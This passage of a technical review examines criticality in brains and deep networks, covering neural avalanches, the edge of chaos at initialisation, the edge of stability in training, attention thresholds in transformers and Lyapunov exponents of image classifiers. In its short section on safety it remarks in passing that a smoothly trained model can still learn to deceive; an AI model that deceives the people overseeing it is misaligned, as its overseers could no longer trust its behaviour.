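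u ∫₀^∞ A(t − x) e^(−x/m) dx,

a running total of past activity in which an event m ago counts 37 percent as much as one now. Regions that were active at different times therefore respond differently to the same input, long after the activity has ended.

In their simulations, power laws appeared when the ratio of time scales was between about 25 and 82. Below that range there was little activity, and above it activity never stopped. They infer from this a broad phase that, unlike Shew's critical combinations, covers a range of values and so needs no fine tuning. However, a network near an edge of this phase could still be critical.

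They reinterpret the blocked-eye experiment accordingly. A large disturbance upsets the slow resources, and long-range correlations return only once the resources have built up a new record of activity. Recovery should therefore be delayed even if nothing pulls the network towards a critical point.

The time scales are a problem for this explanation. Sipling and colleagues estimate that synaptic vesicles recover in seconds and chemical energy in seconds to minutes, far too fast for a recovery that takes a day or two. The slowest process they list, the adjustment of synaptic strengths over hours to days, would fit. But that process is also an obvious candidate for the feedback that tunes a brain to criticality, so its fit is not evidence for their account over criticality. It is also far slower than anything they simulated. Their simulated slow processes were 25 to 82 times slower than the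 fast activity, or about 0.25 to 0.8 seconds if fast activity changes over about 10 milliseconds. They say the effect requires only a large gap between the time scales, but activity in their simulations never stopped once the gap became too large.

A proposed experiment could separate the two accounts. Researchers would add increasing amounts of 2-deoxyglucose, a drug that slows the production of chemical energy, to cultured neurons. This should slow the recycling of vesicles, which optical sensors can track while electrodes record avalanches. If the culture is at a critical point, small changes in the resource time scale should turn the power law into an exponential. If it is in a broad phase, the power law should persist over a wide range of time scales.

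A rapid loss of the power law would count strongly against a broad phase. Persistence would be harder to interpret, because a self-tuning network might compensate for the drug, or the drug might move the network along Shew's curve of critical combinations instead of off it. Adding the drug quickly would leave less time for compensation, and measuring its other effects on excitability would help check for movement along the curve.

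*Glucose metabolism echoes long-range temporal correlations in the human brain*, from June 2026, found a robust association between a brain region's glucose use and the Hurst exponent of its activity, a measure of long-range temporal correlations. The study is observational, so the direction of cause is unclear. Slow metabolism might produce the correlations, maintaining the correlations might take a lot of energy, or the region's wiring might explain both its glucose use and the correlations.

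### Efficient coding and the question of benefit

Most studies of function vary a network's distance from criticality and measure how well it performs. Safavi, Chalk and colleagues (2024), in *Signatures of criticality in efficient coding networks*, instead optimised a network of simulated neurons to encode an input accurately, without aiming for criticality, and then looked at its avalanches.

In a network of 100 neurons, the distribution of avalanche sizes depended on the level of noise. With little noise, many neurons fired together and large avalanches dominated. With a lot of noise, the sizes followed an exponential distribution. At an intermediate level, they followed a power law and the avalanches satisfied the exponent relation. The error in reconstructing the input was smallest at the same noise level. In networks of 50 to 400 neurons, the noise level that minimized the error stayed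 close to the one that produced the power law. The cut-off in avalanche size grew with the network, as it should at a critical point.

This result removes one common worry, that researchers find critical signatures because they built a model with a critical point. It does not show that criticality improves the coding. Synchrony could explain both results. When neurons fire together, they waste spikes on repeating the same information and produce oversized avalanches. Too much noise makes the spikes uninformative and breaks up the avalanches. An intermediate level of synchrony would then be best for coding and give the widest mix of avalanche sizes, with neither causing the other.

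The error depended less on noise in larger networks, whereas the effects of a critical point normally become sharper with size. This suggests that criticality may not explain the improved coding, but it is not decisive, because larger networks can also average out noise. A better test would change the avalanches without changing the noise, for instance by adjusting the delays between neurons, and check whether coding is still best when the avalanches follow a power law. Safavi and colleagues say it is unknown why such avalanches would help coding.

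Sipling and colleagues question whether the brain needs to be optimal. An animal may only need to perform a task well enough, and beyond that point saving energy may matter more. Evidence that performance peaks near criticality therefore does not by itself explain why evolution would keep a brain there. Hengen has described more direct evidence. According to him, mice learned to hunt cockroaches in about one-fifth of the usual time after the laboratory altered their sleep to strengthen near-critical activity. The result would be important if it holds up, but in 2025 Hengen was still withholding the method until publication. Altering sleep could also improve learning in ways unrelated to criticality.

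### Measuring distance from criticality

In *Exploring the role of criticality in neural systems* (November 2026), Erdi and Ribeiro consider criticality an invaluable framework but still ask what would count as definitive evidence. Hengen and Shew want researchers to ask how far a brain is from criticality instead of whether it is critical. This is a more sensible question for a living system, but answering it requires an agreed way to measure the distance.

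Two measures of criticality sometimes disagree. One is the gap between the measured and predicted values of γ. The other, d2, tests whether fluctuations look alike across time scales and, unlike avalanche analysis, includes the silent periods. The two usually agree in awake animals. In newborn ferrets, however, where long silences separate bursts of activity, the avalanches look critical while d2 indicates that the cortex is not. Shew explains the disagreement by saying that there are several types of criticality. That may be right, but then a claim about a set-point has to specify which type the brain is regulating.

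*Defining and measuring proximity to criticality based on univariate time series* (October 2026) calls the existing methods a "zoo of ad hoc tools" and proposes a formal definition of distance to criticality. It applies the definition to autoregressive models, which predict a signal's next value from its previous ones. The simplest one multiplies the last value by a number and adds noise. As that number approaches 1, the model becomes a random walk. A common definition would make studies easier to compare, but no analysis of a single signal can show whether its slow changes come from interactions between neurons or from a slow input.

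*Two views of the brain are reconciled by a unifying principle* (Fosque, Shew and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of criticality to models with only a few variables. This could connect criticality with much older work on neural dynamics. It also weakens its link to phase transitions, which require many units.

Recording methods also affect the measured distance from criticality. In one of the papers that Erdi and Ribeiro introduce, Li and colleagues analysed a simulated network whose dynamics never changed. Using different time bins and corrections for the recording method still shifted the exponents substantially.

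Larger recordings may also change what the set-point hypothesis has to explain. Stefens, Rajpal and colleagues (2026), in *Arousal-informed neuronal avalanches operate near criticality*, recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice. They found several overlapping subnetworks at different distances from the critical point, instead of one state for the whole area. The subnetwork whose avalanches followed the animal's arousal was closest to the critical point and had the best dynamic range. However, arousal is also a natural candidate for a latent variable. Applying the same analysis to simulated unconnected neurons driven by the measured arousal signal would show how much of the result requires interactions.

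## Signal propagation and step size as thresholds that theory predicts

Neuroscientists do not know for certain which control parameter would move a cortex across a threshold, or where the threshold lies. For two claims about artificial networks, theory specifies both the control parameter and the threshold before anyone collects data, so an experiment can prove the claims wrong. The first claim is about how far information travels through a deep network before training, and the second is about how sharply curved the loss becomes during training.

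### How differences between inputs grow or shrink

A deep network passes its input through many layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a function φ, such as tanh, which maps any number to the range from −1 to 1. The weights and biases are random before training. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, calculated how such a random network transforms its inputs when its layers are very wide.

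With N units per layer, the weights have variance σ_w²/N and the biases have variance σ_b². (Neither has anything to do with the branching ratio σ.) The total input h to a unit is a sum of many independent random terms, so across a layer these totals follow a bell curve with mean 0 and some variance q. In the next layer the variance is

q′ = σ_w² E[φ(√q z)²] + σ_b²,

where z is a standard normal variable and E denotes an average. Within about four layers, q usually settles at a steady value, q*.

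Now feed the network two nearly identical inputs, so that a unit's total differs by a small amount d. Its output differs by φ′(h)d, where φ′ is the slope of φ. The next layer adds up many such differences with independent random weights, so the mean squared difference there is σ_w² times the average of φ′(h)²d². The biases cancel because they are the same for both inputs. If d is unrelated to h, each layer multiplies the mean squared difference by

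χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²].

When χ is below 1, differences between inputs die out, and a deep enough network responds to every input in the same way. Small differences grow when χ is above 1, until even similar inputs look unrelated. The boundary, χ = 1, is the edge of chaos. χ plays the same role as the branching ratio in an avalanche, and half its logarithm is the Lyapunov exponent. The order parameter is the difference that survives in very deep layers, which is zero below the boundary and rises smoothly from zero above it. Simulated networks with 1,000 units per layer closely matched these predictions.

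### Testing the depth limit

Below the threshold, l layers multiply the squared difference by χ^l, which equals e^(−l/ξ), where ξ = −1/ln χ is the depth scale. At χ = 0.95, ξ is about 19.5 layers. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues predicted in *Deep Information Propagation* (2016) that networks much deeper than ξ would not train, because information about the input would be lost on the way. χ also governs the gradients, which travel backwards through the layers and determine how each weight should change. The gradients vanish when χ is below 1 and explode when it is above 1. In random networks of 240 layers, they shrank or grew exponentially at close to the predicted rates.

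Schoenholz and colleagues then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), with σ_w² between 1 and 4. Training worked up to a depth of about 6ξ on both datasets and with two training algorithms.

| χ | Depth scale ξ (layers) | Deepest trainable network, at 6ξ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 3.3 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 9.5 | 57 |
| 0.95 | 19.5 | 117 |
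| 0.98 | 49.5 | 297 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 6,000 |

Schoenholz and colleagues took the factor of six from their results, not from the theory, and could not explain it. The theory did predict how the limit would move as σ_w² changed, and that dependence is much harder to match by luck.

Dropout, which silences random units during training, provided a second test. It makes two copies of the same input become different as they pass through the network, so the theory predicts that even a tiny amount of dropout removes the critical point and limits how deep a trainable network can be. When Schoenholz and colleagues silenced 1 percent of units, networks stopped training beyond about 100 layers, and the predicted depth scale still matched the trainable region. Brain researchers can't run a comparable test, because no known drug removes a critical point without changing the rest of the cortex.

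Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, extended the theory to convolutional networks, which process images with small filters. They found the same threshold, and 6ξ again matched the depth limit on MNIST. They then trained plain networks of 10,000 layers, without the usual aids for deep networks. Setting χ to 1 was not enough for this, because χ is an average and some differences can still grow while others shrink. They therefore also used orthogonal weights, which preserve the length of every signal. Even then, being trainable did not ensure that a network performed well. Very deep networks fitted their training images perfectly but did worse on new ones until a further change let fine spatial detail through.

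### Where the theory stops being useful

Most networks have fewer than 10,000 layers, and the table shows that shallower networks can start further from the threshold. With 20 layers, any χ between 0.74 and 1 should work. *If dropout limits trainable depth, does critical initialisation still matter?* (2019), a large statistical study of networks with dropout, found that networks initialised at the critical point trained about as fast and were about as accurate, on average, as those initialised elsewhere, except at extreme values.

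*The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) objects that this literature never defines "signal propagation". The phrase deserves the criticism, because it makes a preserved correlation sound like preserved meaning. The objection weakens the case for the depth limit less, because χ has an exact definition and the training experiments tested predictions derived from it.

A more serious problem is that many networks at the edge of chaos train badly. The condition χ = 1 holds along a line of σ_w² and σ_b² values. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues, 2026), which also measures avalanches in these networks (see the next section), reports that networks on this line train poorly unless σ_b² is very small. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) suggests a reason. On most of the line, two inputs still end up indistinguishable, only more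 slowly. The final correlation between two inputs depends on their initial similarity at only one point on the line, which for tanh is σ_w² = 1 and σ_b² = 0.

Let ε be 1 minus the correlation between two inputs. At χ = 1, a layer leaves ε unchanged to first order, but the second-order term reduces it to about ε − kε² for some constant k. After l layers, ε is about 1/(1/ε₀ + kl), where ε₀ is its starting value. If k is 0.1, pairs that start at 0.2 and 0.8 reach about 0.029 and 0.032 after 300 layers, so the difference between the pairs has almost disappeared. For tanh, k is about 2q*² when q* is small, so reducing the bias variance preserves differences for longer by lowering q*.

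Ghavasieh and colleagues favour a different explanation, that networks learn best where signal strength responds most to a change in σ_w². Under both explanations, networks should train better with small biases, so the poor training on the rest of the line is not evidence for one over the other.

The calculation also assumes infinitely wide layers. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) derives a correction to the threshold that shrinks as 1/N, where N is the layer width, a form of finite-size scaling. In 96-layer tanh networks 64 units wide, initializing at the corrected threshold gave 95.2 percent accuracy on MNIST, the same within error as initializing at the uncorrected one. The infinite-width theory is therefore accurate enough for some narrow networks.

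Training changes the weights, so they are no longer independent random numbers. Ghavasieh and colleagues do not generally expect trained networks to stay near criticality, because a task introduces its own scales. The theory describes networks at the start of training, so a successful test of it is not evidence that a trained model is critical.

### Transformers

Language models use the transformer design, in which a step called self-attention lets each token (a word or part of a word) take in information from the others. For each token, self-attention computes a score a for every other token and weights that token's information in proportion to e^a. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) calculated a threshold for this step in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, using a model from the physics of disordered materials.

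Before training, the attention scores are random. Suppose there are T unrelated tokens and the scores a have standard deviation β√(ln T), where β is the control parameter. For β below √2, the T values of e^a add up to about T^(1+β²/2), and the largest is about T^(β√2). The largest token's share of the attention is therefore about T^(−(1−β/√2)²), which goes to zero as the text gets longer, and each token attends to all the others almost equally. Above √2, a few tokens chosen by chance take nearly all the attention.

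Below the threshold, equal attention replaces every token with the same average, which Giorlandino and Goldt call rank collapse. Above it, attention fixes on a few random tokens and training becomes unstable. Giorlandino and Goldt recommend starting below the threshold and preventing rank collapse with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Plain networks, in contrast, do best at the threshold itself.

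Residual connections have no fixed threshold. If a layer did nothing but add r times its input to the averaged output, it would multiply the difference between two nearly identical tokens by r²/(1 + r²), which is 0.5 at r = 1 and 0.96 at r = 5. This factor approaches 1 as r grows but never reaches it, so deeper transformers need stronger residual connections. The critical β also depends on the standard length to which normalisation rescales every token.

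Giorlandino and Goldt tried to train a 60-layer transformer from two starting points in each of three predicted regimes, and all four runs in the collapse regimes failed. The six runs broadly support the theory but cannot show exactly where the boundaries lie. The attention threshold is also not sharp in practice. With 1,000 tokens and β = 1, well below the threshold of √2, the top-scoring token typically already gets about a fifth of the attention.

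Repeated multiplication across layers also explains two failures in other parts of large models, without any phase transition. *mHC* (2025) examines hyper-connections, which replace the fixed residual connection with learned mixing between several parallel streams. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the combined mixing over many layers amplified signals, and the loss surged at around step 12,000. A gain of 5 percent per layer would multiply a signal by nearly 19 over 60 layers. *mHC* makes the rows and columns of each mixing matrix sum to one, which stops the product of the matrices from amplifying signals. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on another large model, describes abnormally large activations that built up because a scaling factor could reach 2 at every layer. The developers gradually lowered that maximum to 1 during training.

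### A limit on curvature

The second threshold appears during training. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the weights against the gradient, by a distance proportional to a step size η. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, the loss is λx²/2, where x is the distance from the bottom, and its gradient is λx. One step therefore changes x to

x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x.

The distance shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, so λ must be below 2/η. With a step size of 0.01, the limit is 200. At λ = 220, each step multiplies x by −1.2, so the weights jump from one side of the valley to the other and are about six times as far from the bottom after ten steps. In a real network, the limit applies to the curvature in the most sharply curved direction.

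In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues tracked this curvature while training on the whole dataset at every step. The curvature rose until it reached 2/η, then stayed at or just above that value. The loss no longer fell at every step, but it kept falling over longer periods. They named this regime the edge of stability.

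They then moved the threshold by cutting the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training. The curvature immediately began to rise and stopped rising only when training was back at the edge. They also added momentum, which carries over part of the previous step and changes the predicted limit. With a step size of 0.01 and a momentum of 0.9, for example, the predicted limit is 380 for one common type of momentum and 136 for another. Across the settings they tried, the curvature levelled off at the predicted limit.

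This is stronger evidence than any fitted exponent in the brain debate, because the formulas have no adjustable constants and predicted where the curvature would stop in networks of different designs.

The curvature's rise towards the limit is less well understood, and Cohen and colleagues could not explain it. The rise was weaker in wider networks and on easier tasks. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) argues that the curvature rises only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilise and the effective step size lets it grow.

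### Why the curvature stays there

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why training does not diverge when the curvature reaches 2/η. In a valley that is narrower in some places than in others, training drifts towards the narrow part as long as the weights stay near the bottom, and the curvature rises. Once the curvature passes 2/η, the weights start swinging from wall to wall. High on the walls, the loss λx²/2 is lower where the valley is wider and λ is therefore smaller, so the gradient also pushes the weights towards the wide part. The curvature then drops below 2/η, the swings die down and the drift resumes.

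Let y be the amount by which the curvature exceeds 2/η. In simplified form, each step changes the two quantities as follows:

x becomes −(1 + ηy)x, and y becomes y + η(a − bx²/2).

Here a is the strength of the drift towards higher curvature, and b measures how quickly the curvature changes along the valley. When x² exceeds 2a/b, the swings outweigh the drift. The equations have the same form as a standard predator-prey model.

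The derivation assumes that the drift exists and that only one direction is unstable at a time. The second assumption may be too simple for transformers. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports 144 training runs of a very small transformer in which several directions took part in the instability. The curvature still ended between 1.00 and 1.21 times the limit of 2/η in every run.

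### Is this self-organised criticality?

At the edge of stability, a slow drift pushes the system towards a threshold and a fast response pushes it back, much as in the sandpile. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) calls it "suggestive" to relate this behaviour to self-organised criticality. The evidence for self-tuning is also stronger here than it was for the rats that lost sight in one eye, because the threshold comes from a separate calculation.

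But the threshold is not a critical point in the sense used for magnets and brains, which requires many units. The limit 2/η applies even to a single variable in a single valley. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, reproduced the behaviour with a simple constructed function, so it does not need a large network. Making a network wider can even remove the behaviour, because under one standard way of scaling the weights, the curvature of an infinitely wide network does not change during training and so never climbs to the limit. The phrase "self-tuning to a stability limit" describes the evidence without implying correlations at every scale or universal exponents.

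*Self-organized criticality in neural networks* (Katsnelson, Vanchurin and Westerhout, 2021) makes the broader claim that learning generally pulls networks towards a self-organised critical state. The claim is based on an analytical model and simulations in which the trained weights follow a scale-invariant distribution. Scale invariance can arise in many ways, so the claim needs a test like the one by Cohen and colleagues, who moved a known threshold and checked whether the system followed.

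The edge of stability is not evidence of a benefit either. In one comparison, training took 3,700 steps with a step size small enough to stay below the stability limit and 1,000 steps with a larger one. The larger step size is enough to explain the difference.

### Large language models

Developers train language models with algorithms such as AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, rather than with plain gradient descent. They also estimate the gradient from small batches of text. Random variation between batches changes the stability limit, so the curvature alone no longer determines it.

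Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, handled this by simulation. At more than 3,000 points in over 100 training runs, they replaced the loss with a simple quadratic approximation and tried various step sizes on it. They counted training as at the edge if the approximation became unstable close to the step size actually in use. They first had to correct for directions in which the loss curves downwards, because these make the approximation unstable at any step size.

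Models with 43 million to 787 million parameters spent much of their training at the edge, but left it when the step size dropped far enough. Smaller batches kept them away from it. The feedback also has limits, since at a peak step size of 0.04 the largest stable step averaged only about a tenth of the one in use, and the final loss was higher. This is good evidence that the edge matters for real language models, but it is a weaker test than the original because Cai and colleagues measured the threshold at each point instead of calculating it in advance.

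In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) measured curvature with less compute by finding the smallest step in the current direction that would raise the loss, which takes five or six evaluations of the model. With this measure, they showed that curvature keeps rising throughout the training of OLMo-2, an openly published model with 7 billion parameters.

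### Uses for safety

Both thresholds are useful mainly for keeping training stable. Engineers can use signal propagation theory to choose starting weights and spot designs that amplify signals, and they can use curvature to check whether the step size is too large. Being close to the edge of stability would be a poor warning sign, because healthy training often spends much of its time there. A step size far above the largest stable one is a better warning sign, as in Cai and colleagues' runs with oversized steps.

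One result from Kalra and colleagues relates more directly to a model's behavior. When they fine-tuned a pre-trained model on mathematics, its mathematics score improved with steps large enough to leave the region that pre-training had found, but smaller steps better preserved its score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Mixing in more pre-training data helped keep the model in that region. Developers could use the same measure to check whether fine-tuning is likely to damage safety training, but Kalra and colleagues did not test this. Neither threshold measures what a network has learned, and a model that trains smoothly can still learn to deceive.

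## Avalanches and Lyapunov exponents in deep networks

Researchers calculated the depth limit and the edge of stability before they looked for them. Others started with the tests that neuroscientists use on recordings and applied them to artificial networks. This avoids the problems of subsampling and overlapping electrodes, but null models can still pass the tests, as they did in the brain debate.

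### Avalanches across layers

In a brain recording, silent moments separate avalanches, but a deep network has no silent moments because every layer responds to every input. Ghavasieh and colleagues therefore count layers instead of time bins and compare the signal with its starting strength. An avalanche ends when the signal first falls below that strength. Its duration is the number of layers before this happens, and its size is the signal's excess over its starting strength, summed over those layers.

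They applied this definition to untrained tanh networks with 3,000 layers, 25 to 1,000 units per layer, random weights and no biases. They fed in very weak random inputs, drawing new weights after every 5,000, and collected about four million avalanches for each width. Avalanche sizes followed a power law over more than three powers of ten, and durations over more than two. As the networks got wider, τ approached 1.34 and α approached 1.53. In the widest networks γ was 1.53, the exponent relation predicted 1.59, and the average avalanche shapes collapsed best at 1.58 ± 0.11.

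Ghavasieh and colleagues conclude that these networks have a genuine phase transition of the same type as Barkhausen noise, the crackling of a magnet. Experiments on Barkhausen noise give a τ of 1.33 ± 0.05 and an α of 1.50 ± 0.07.

The good reason to believe in the transition comes from mean-field theory, not from the avalanches. Without biases, the signal strength in very deep layers is zero when the weight variance σ_w² is below 1, and it rises continuously from zero as σ_w² increases past 1. The network therefore has a control parameter, an order parameter and a known threshold, and it is less clear what the avalanches add.

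### A random walk in the logarithm of the signal

The measured exponents are also close to those of random-walk excursions (τ = 4/3, α = 3/2 and γ = 3/2). Ghavasieh and colleagues do not make this comparison, so the explanation below is an inference from their setup.

Each layer multiplies the signal's strength by a random factor, so the logarithm of the strength takes a random step. The inputs are so weak, about 0.003 per unit in the widest networks, that tanh is almost linear and the factor does not depend on the signal's strength. If the weights are tuned so that the signal neither grows nor shrinks on average, the steps are unbiased. The avalanche ends when the walk first drops below its starting point, which gives α = 3/2.

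When the logarithm has risen by x, the strength has grown by a fraction e^x − 1 of its starting value, which is close to x if x is small. The avalanche's size is then roughly the area under the walk, which gives the other two exponents. Because e^x − 1 is slightly larger than x, high excursions add more to the size than their area, which should push γ a little above 1.5. The steps get smaller as the network gets wider, so this distortion should shrink too.

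Sussillo and Abbott had already described such a walk in *Random Walk Initialization for Training Very Deep Feedforward Networks* (2014), mainly for the error signals that travel backwards during training. For networks without a nonlinearity, they calculated that the walk is unbiased when σ_w is about e^(1/(2N)), where N is the width. This is slightly above 1 because gains and losses of equal percentage do not cancel, so a 10 percent gain followed by a 10 percent loss leaves 99 percent of the original value.

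Ghavasieh and colleagues also set their weights slightly above the threshold. For each width, they tried a range of offsets and kept the one that gave the straightest log-log plots.

| Width N | Excess of σ_w over 1 for an unbiased walk | Excess chosen for the straightest plots |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| 50 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| 75 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 0.0025 | 0.002 |
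| 500 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |

The paper's notation does not make clear whether the chosen values apply to σ_w or to σ_w². If they apply to σ_w², the middle column doubles, and the two columns still agree to within a factor of 2.5.

Choosing weights by the straightness of the plot makes the straight lines partly a product of the search. This would be a serious flaw in a study that had to establish whether a threshold exists, but it matters less here because theory puts a threshold close to the chosen values. The exponents are more informative, since nobody selected for them, but *Avalanche size distribution in a random walk model* argues that a τ of 4/3 should appear in any random walk whose large steps are rare.

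The explanation depends on weak inputs. *Optimal Initialization in Depth* (Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle, 2026) proved that the logarithm of the signal spreads out like a random walk in networks that use leaky ReLU instead of tanh, but its simulations showed that the result does not carry over to tanh in general. Tanh shrinks strong signals, so larger weights are needed to compensate. This fits another finding by Ghavasieh and colleagues, that the best power laws appeared at a σ_w² of about 1.05 instead of 1.005 when they made the input 17 times as strong.

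A random walk would also explain why the steady signal strength follows the exponents of directed percolation but the avalanches do not. Avalanches in that class, which includes the critical branching process, have τ = 3/2 and α = 2. In a branching process, each active unit activates others independently, so random changes in activity grow only as the square root of activity. In the deep network, they grow in proportion to the signal. Villegas and colleagues add that it is debatable whether to call random-walk excursions avalanches, because they end at an arbitrary threshold rather than when activity dies out. The deep network's avalanches also end at such a threshold, when the signal falls below its starting strength.

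Ghavasieh and colleagues report no null model. The easiest one would be the same network with tanh removed, so that each layer only multiplies by random weights. If that network's avalanches had the same exponents, the exponents would come from multiplying random numbers, and the resemblance to cortex would be much less interesting.

### Susceptibility and learning

The results on learning do not depend on the avalanche exponents. Ghavasieh and colleagues trained networks of 300 layers with 300 units each, starting from many combinations of weight variance σ_w² and bias variance. For each combination, they also calculated the susceptibility, which is how steeply the steady signal strength rises with σ_w². Without biases, the susceptibility is infinite at the critical point. Biases remove the critical point and leave a finite peak, which flattens and moves to larger σ_w² as the bias variance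 increases.

The position of the peak correlated with the smallest weight variance that allowed training, at 0.98 on handwritten digits and 0.99 on small photographs. The peak's height, on a logarithmic scale, correlated with the width of the trainable range, at 0.83 on the digits and 0.58 on the photographs. At a bias variance of about 0.006, where the peak was low, networks did not learn the digits.

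This finding is more useful than another power law because it identifies which of two physical quantities predicts training. It also counts against a simple version of the criticality hypothesis, since networks with small biases learn well even though they have no exact critical point.

The correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 are weaker evidence than they look, however, because only the bias variance changes from one point to the next, and both quantities rise with it. Any two quantities that rise together over a short series correlate strongly. For example, the numbers from 1 to 10 have a correlation of 0.97 with their squares. The previous section gave a rival explanation, that biases make different inputs indistinguishable. To separate the effect of susceptibility from this one, researchers would need networks in which high susceptibility and well-preserved differences between inputs occur at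 different settings.

Ghavasieh and colleagues measured accuracy only on the training images. Their results therefore concern whether a very deep network can be fitted at all and do not show that high susceptibility helps it with new images.

### Residual networks

Practical image classifiers use residual connections and normalisation, which rescales the signal at many points. Ghavasieh and colleagues analysed three standard residual networks, again before training, which had 60, 158 and 464 layers if every operation is counted as a layer. Signal strength varied too much between operations for a single threshold to work, so they gave each layer its own, between zero and three standard deviations above that layer's mean. The exponents clustered around γ = 2, the value for a critical branching process, although large avalanches deviated from the power laws, which were weaker than in the plain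 networks.

This γ needs a null model even more than the earlier one. Every avalanche starts at the first layer, so its duration is the depth it reaches, and any trend in signal strength with depth affects γ. If the excess over the threshold grew steadily from layer to layer, the total would be 1 + 2 + ... + T, or about T²/2, giving γ = 2 without any transition. Simulated signals that matched the network's mean and standard deviation in each layer, but had independent random changes, would show how much of the result comes from such trends.

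Varying a control parameter gave better evidence. When Ghavasieh and colleagues changed the scale factor used in normalisation, the networks' activity changed sharply near a scale of 1. They point out that, in earlier work, trained networks performed worse above 1 and below about 0.05. But the networks performed well over roughly the whole range from 0.1 to 1, depending on the learning rate. The threshold therefore looks like the upper edge of a wide safe range, and a network does not have to be near it to work well.

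Neither set of avalanches is evidence about a finished model, which Ghavasieh and colleagues do not generally expect to be critical.

### Trained recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and carries its state forward, so its activity unfolds over time, as it does in a brain recording. In *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ren and Feng (2026) trained LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The networks had between 8 and 128 units, with 28 random starts for each size. Ren and Feng counted a unit as active when its activity was more than a set number of standard deviations from its mean.

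Early in training, the distribution of avalanche sizes in the 8-unit networks fell off exponentially. Around the time the networks performed best on unseen reviews, it followed a power law with a cut-off. The exponent changed substantially when Ren and Feng moved the threshold from 1 to 2 standard deviations, much as it did in the recordings from awake cats. Networks with 16 or more units did not follow a power law at either stage.

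Avalanches in large and small networks are hard to compare, though. If each unit were active 13 percent of the time, independently of the rest, 8 units would all be silent in about a third of time steps, but 128 units would almost never all be silent. Avalanches in the larger network would merge for that reason alone.

Ren and Feng therefore also estimated the branching ratio from how quickly activity loses its correlation with its own past. This method allows for unrecorded units, and it gave similar results when they dropped the threshold. The ratio stayed clearly subcritical, rising to about 0.9 in the smallest networks and remaining lower in the larger ones. Most networks reached about 87 percent accuracy whatever their size, so being nearer to criticality brought no visible advantage.

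The paper also explains how subcritical activity can produce a power law. If each review gives the network its own branching ratio, always below 1, then each review has its own exponential cut-off, and averaging over many cut-offs can produce a power law with an exponent above 3/2. The review acts as a latent variable. Ren and Feng compared early and late training but did not shuffle the weights or the order of the tokens. Shuffling the tokens would help show whether the slow correlations come from the network or from the text.

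### Eighty image classifiers

The boldest claim for criticality in artificial networks is based on Lyapunov exponents, not avalanches. In *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, Vock and Meisel (2025) analysed 80 published classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They argue that a decade of progress has unintentionally moved successful networks towards criticality.

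A Lyapunov exponent usually describes typical growth. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026), for instance, tracks a small difference through the layers and averages its growth over all but the first five. Vock and Meisel instead find the small change to the input that alters the output most. If the network stretches that change by a factor Λ, their exponent is ln Λ divided by the number of modules, a measure of depth. Their second measure of distance from criticality is how far the ratio of average output activity to average input activity is from 1.

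Both measures fell by more than a factor of ten over the decade, and networks closer to zero on either measure were more accurate. All 80 networks had positive Lyapunov exponents, which Vock and Meisel interpret to mean that the networks are slightly supercritical.

Depth alone can produce part of this pattern. Consider a very wide network of L layers that only multiplies by random weights with σ_w = 1, so that it sits exactly at the threshold. A standard result for random matrices gives its largest stretching factor as

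Λ = √((L + 1)^(L+1) / L^L).

With 20 layers, Λ is 7.5 and the exponent is 0.10, and with 200 layers, Λ is 23 and the exponent is 0.016. The exponent therefore makes a network at the threshold look supercritical, but closer to critical the deeper it is. Vock and Meisel anticipated part of this problem by also testing Λ without dividing by depth. More accurate networks had a smaller Λ too. Greater depth alone would make Λ larger, so depth cannot be the whole explanation.

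Calendar year is another possible explanation. Year had a rank correlation of 0.72 with accuracy and −0.46 with the exponent. If year were the only link between accuracy and the exponent, their correlation would be roughly 0.72 × −0.46, or −0.33, which is about 11 percent of the variance. Vock and Meisel fitted 15 statistical models that gave each family of architectures its own baseline accuracy. The two measures of dynamics accounted for 32 to 50 percent of the variance in accuracy, while depth and number of parameters accounted for 7 to 20 percent. Year alone is therefore unlikely to explain the association, but none of the 15 models included it, and adding it would be a simple check.

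Training methods are harder to rule out. *Revisiting ResNets* found that they may matter more than changes in architecture. Vock and Meisel compared old and new weights for the same architectures, both published by the software library that supplied the networks. PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision's Latest Primitives* (2021) describes the update that produced the new weights. With the new weights, median accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, and Λ fell in most networks. But the median fall was only 0.27, and the middle half of the changes spanned 17.7.

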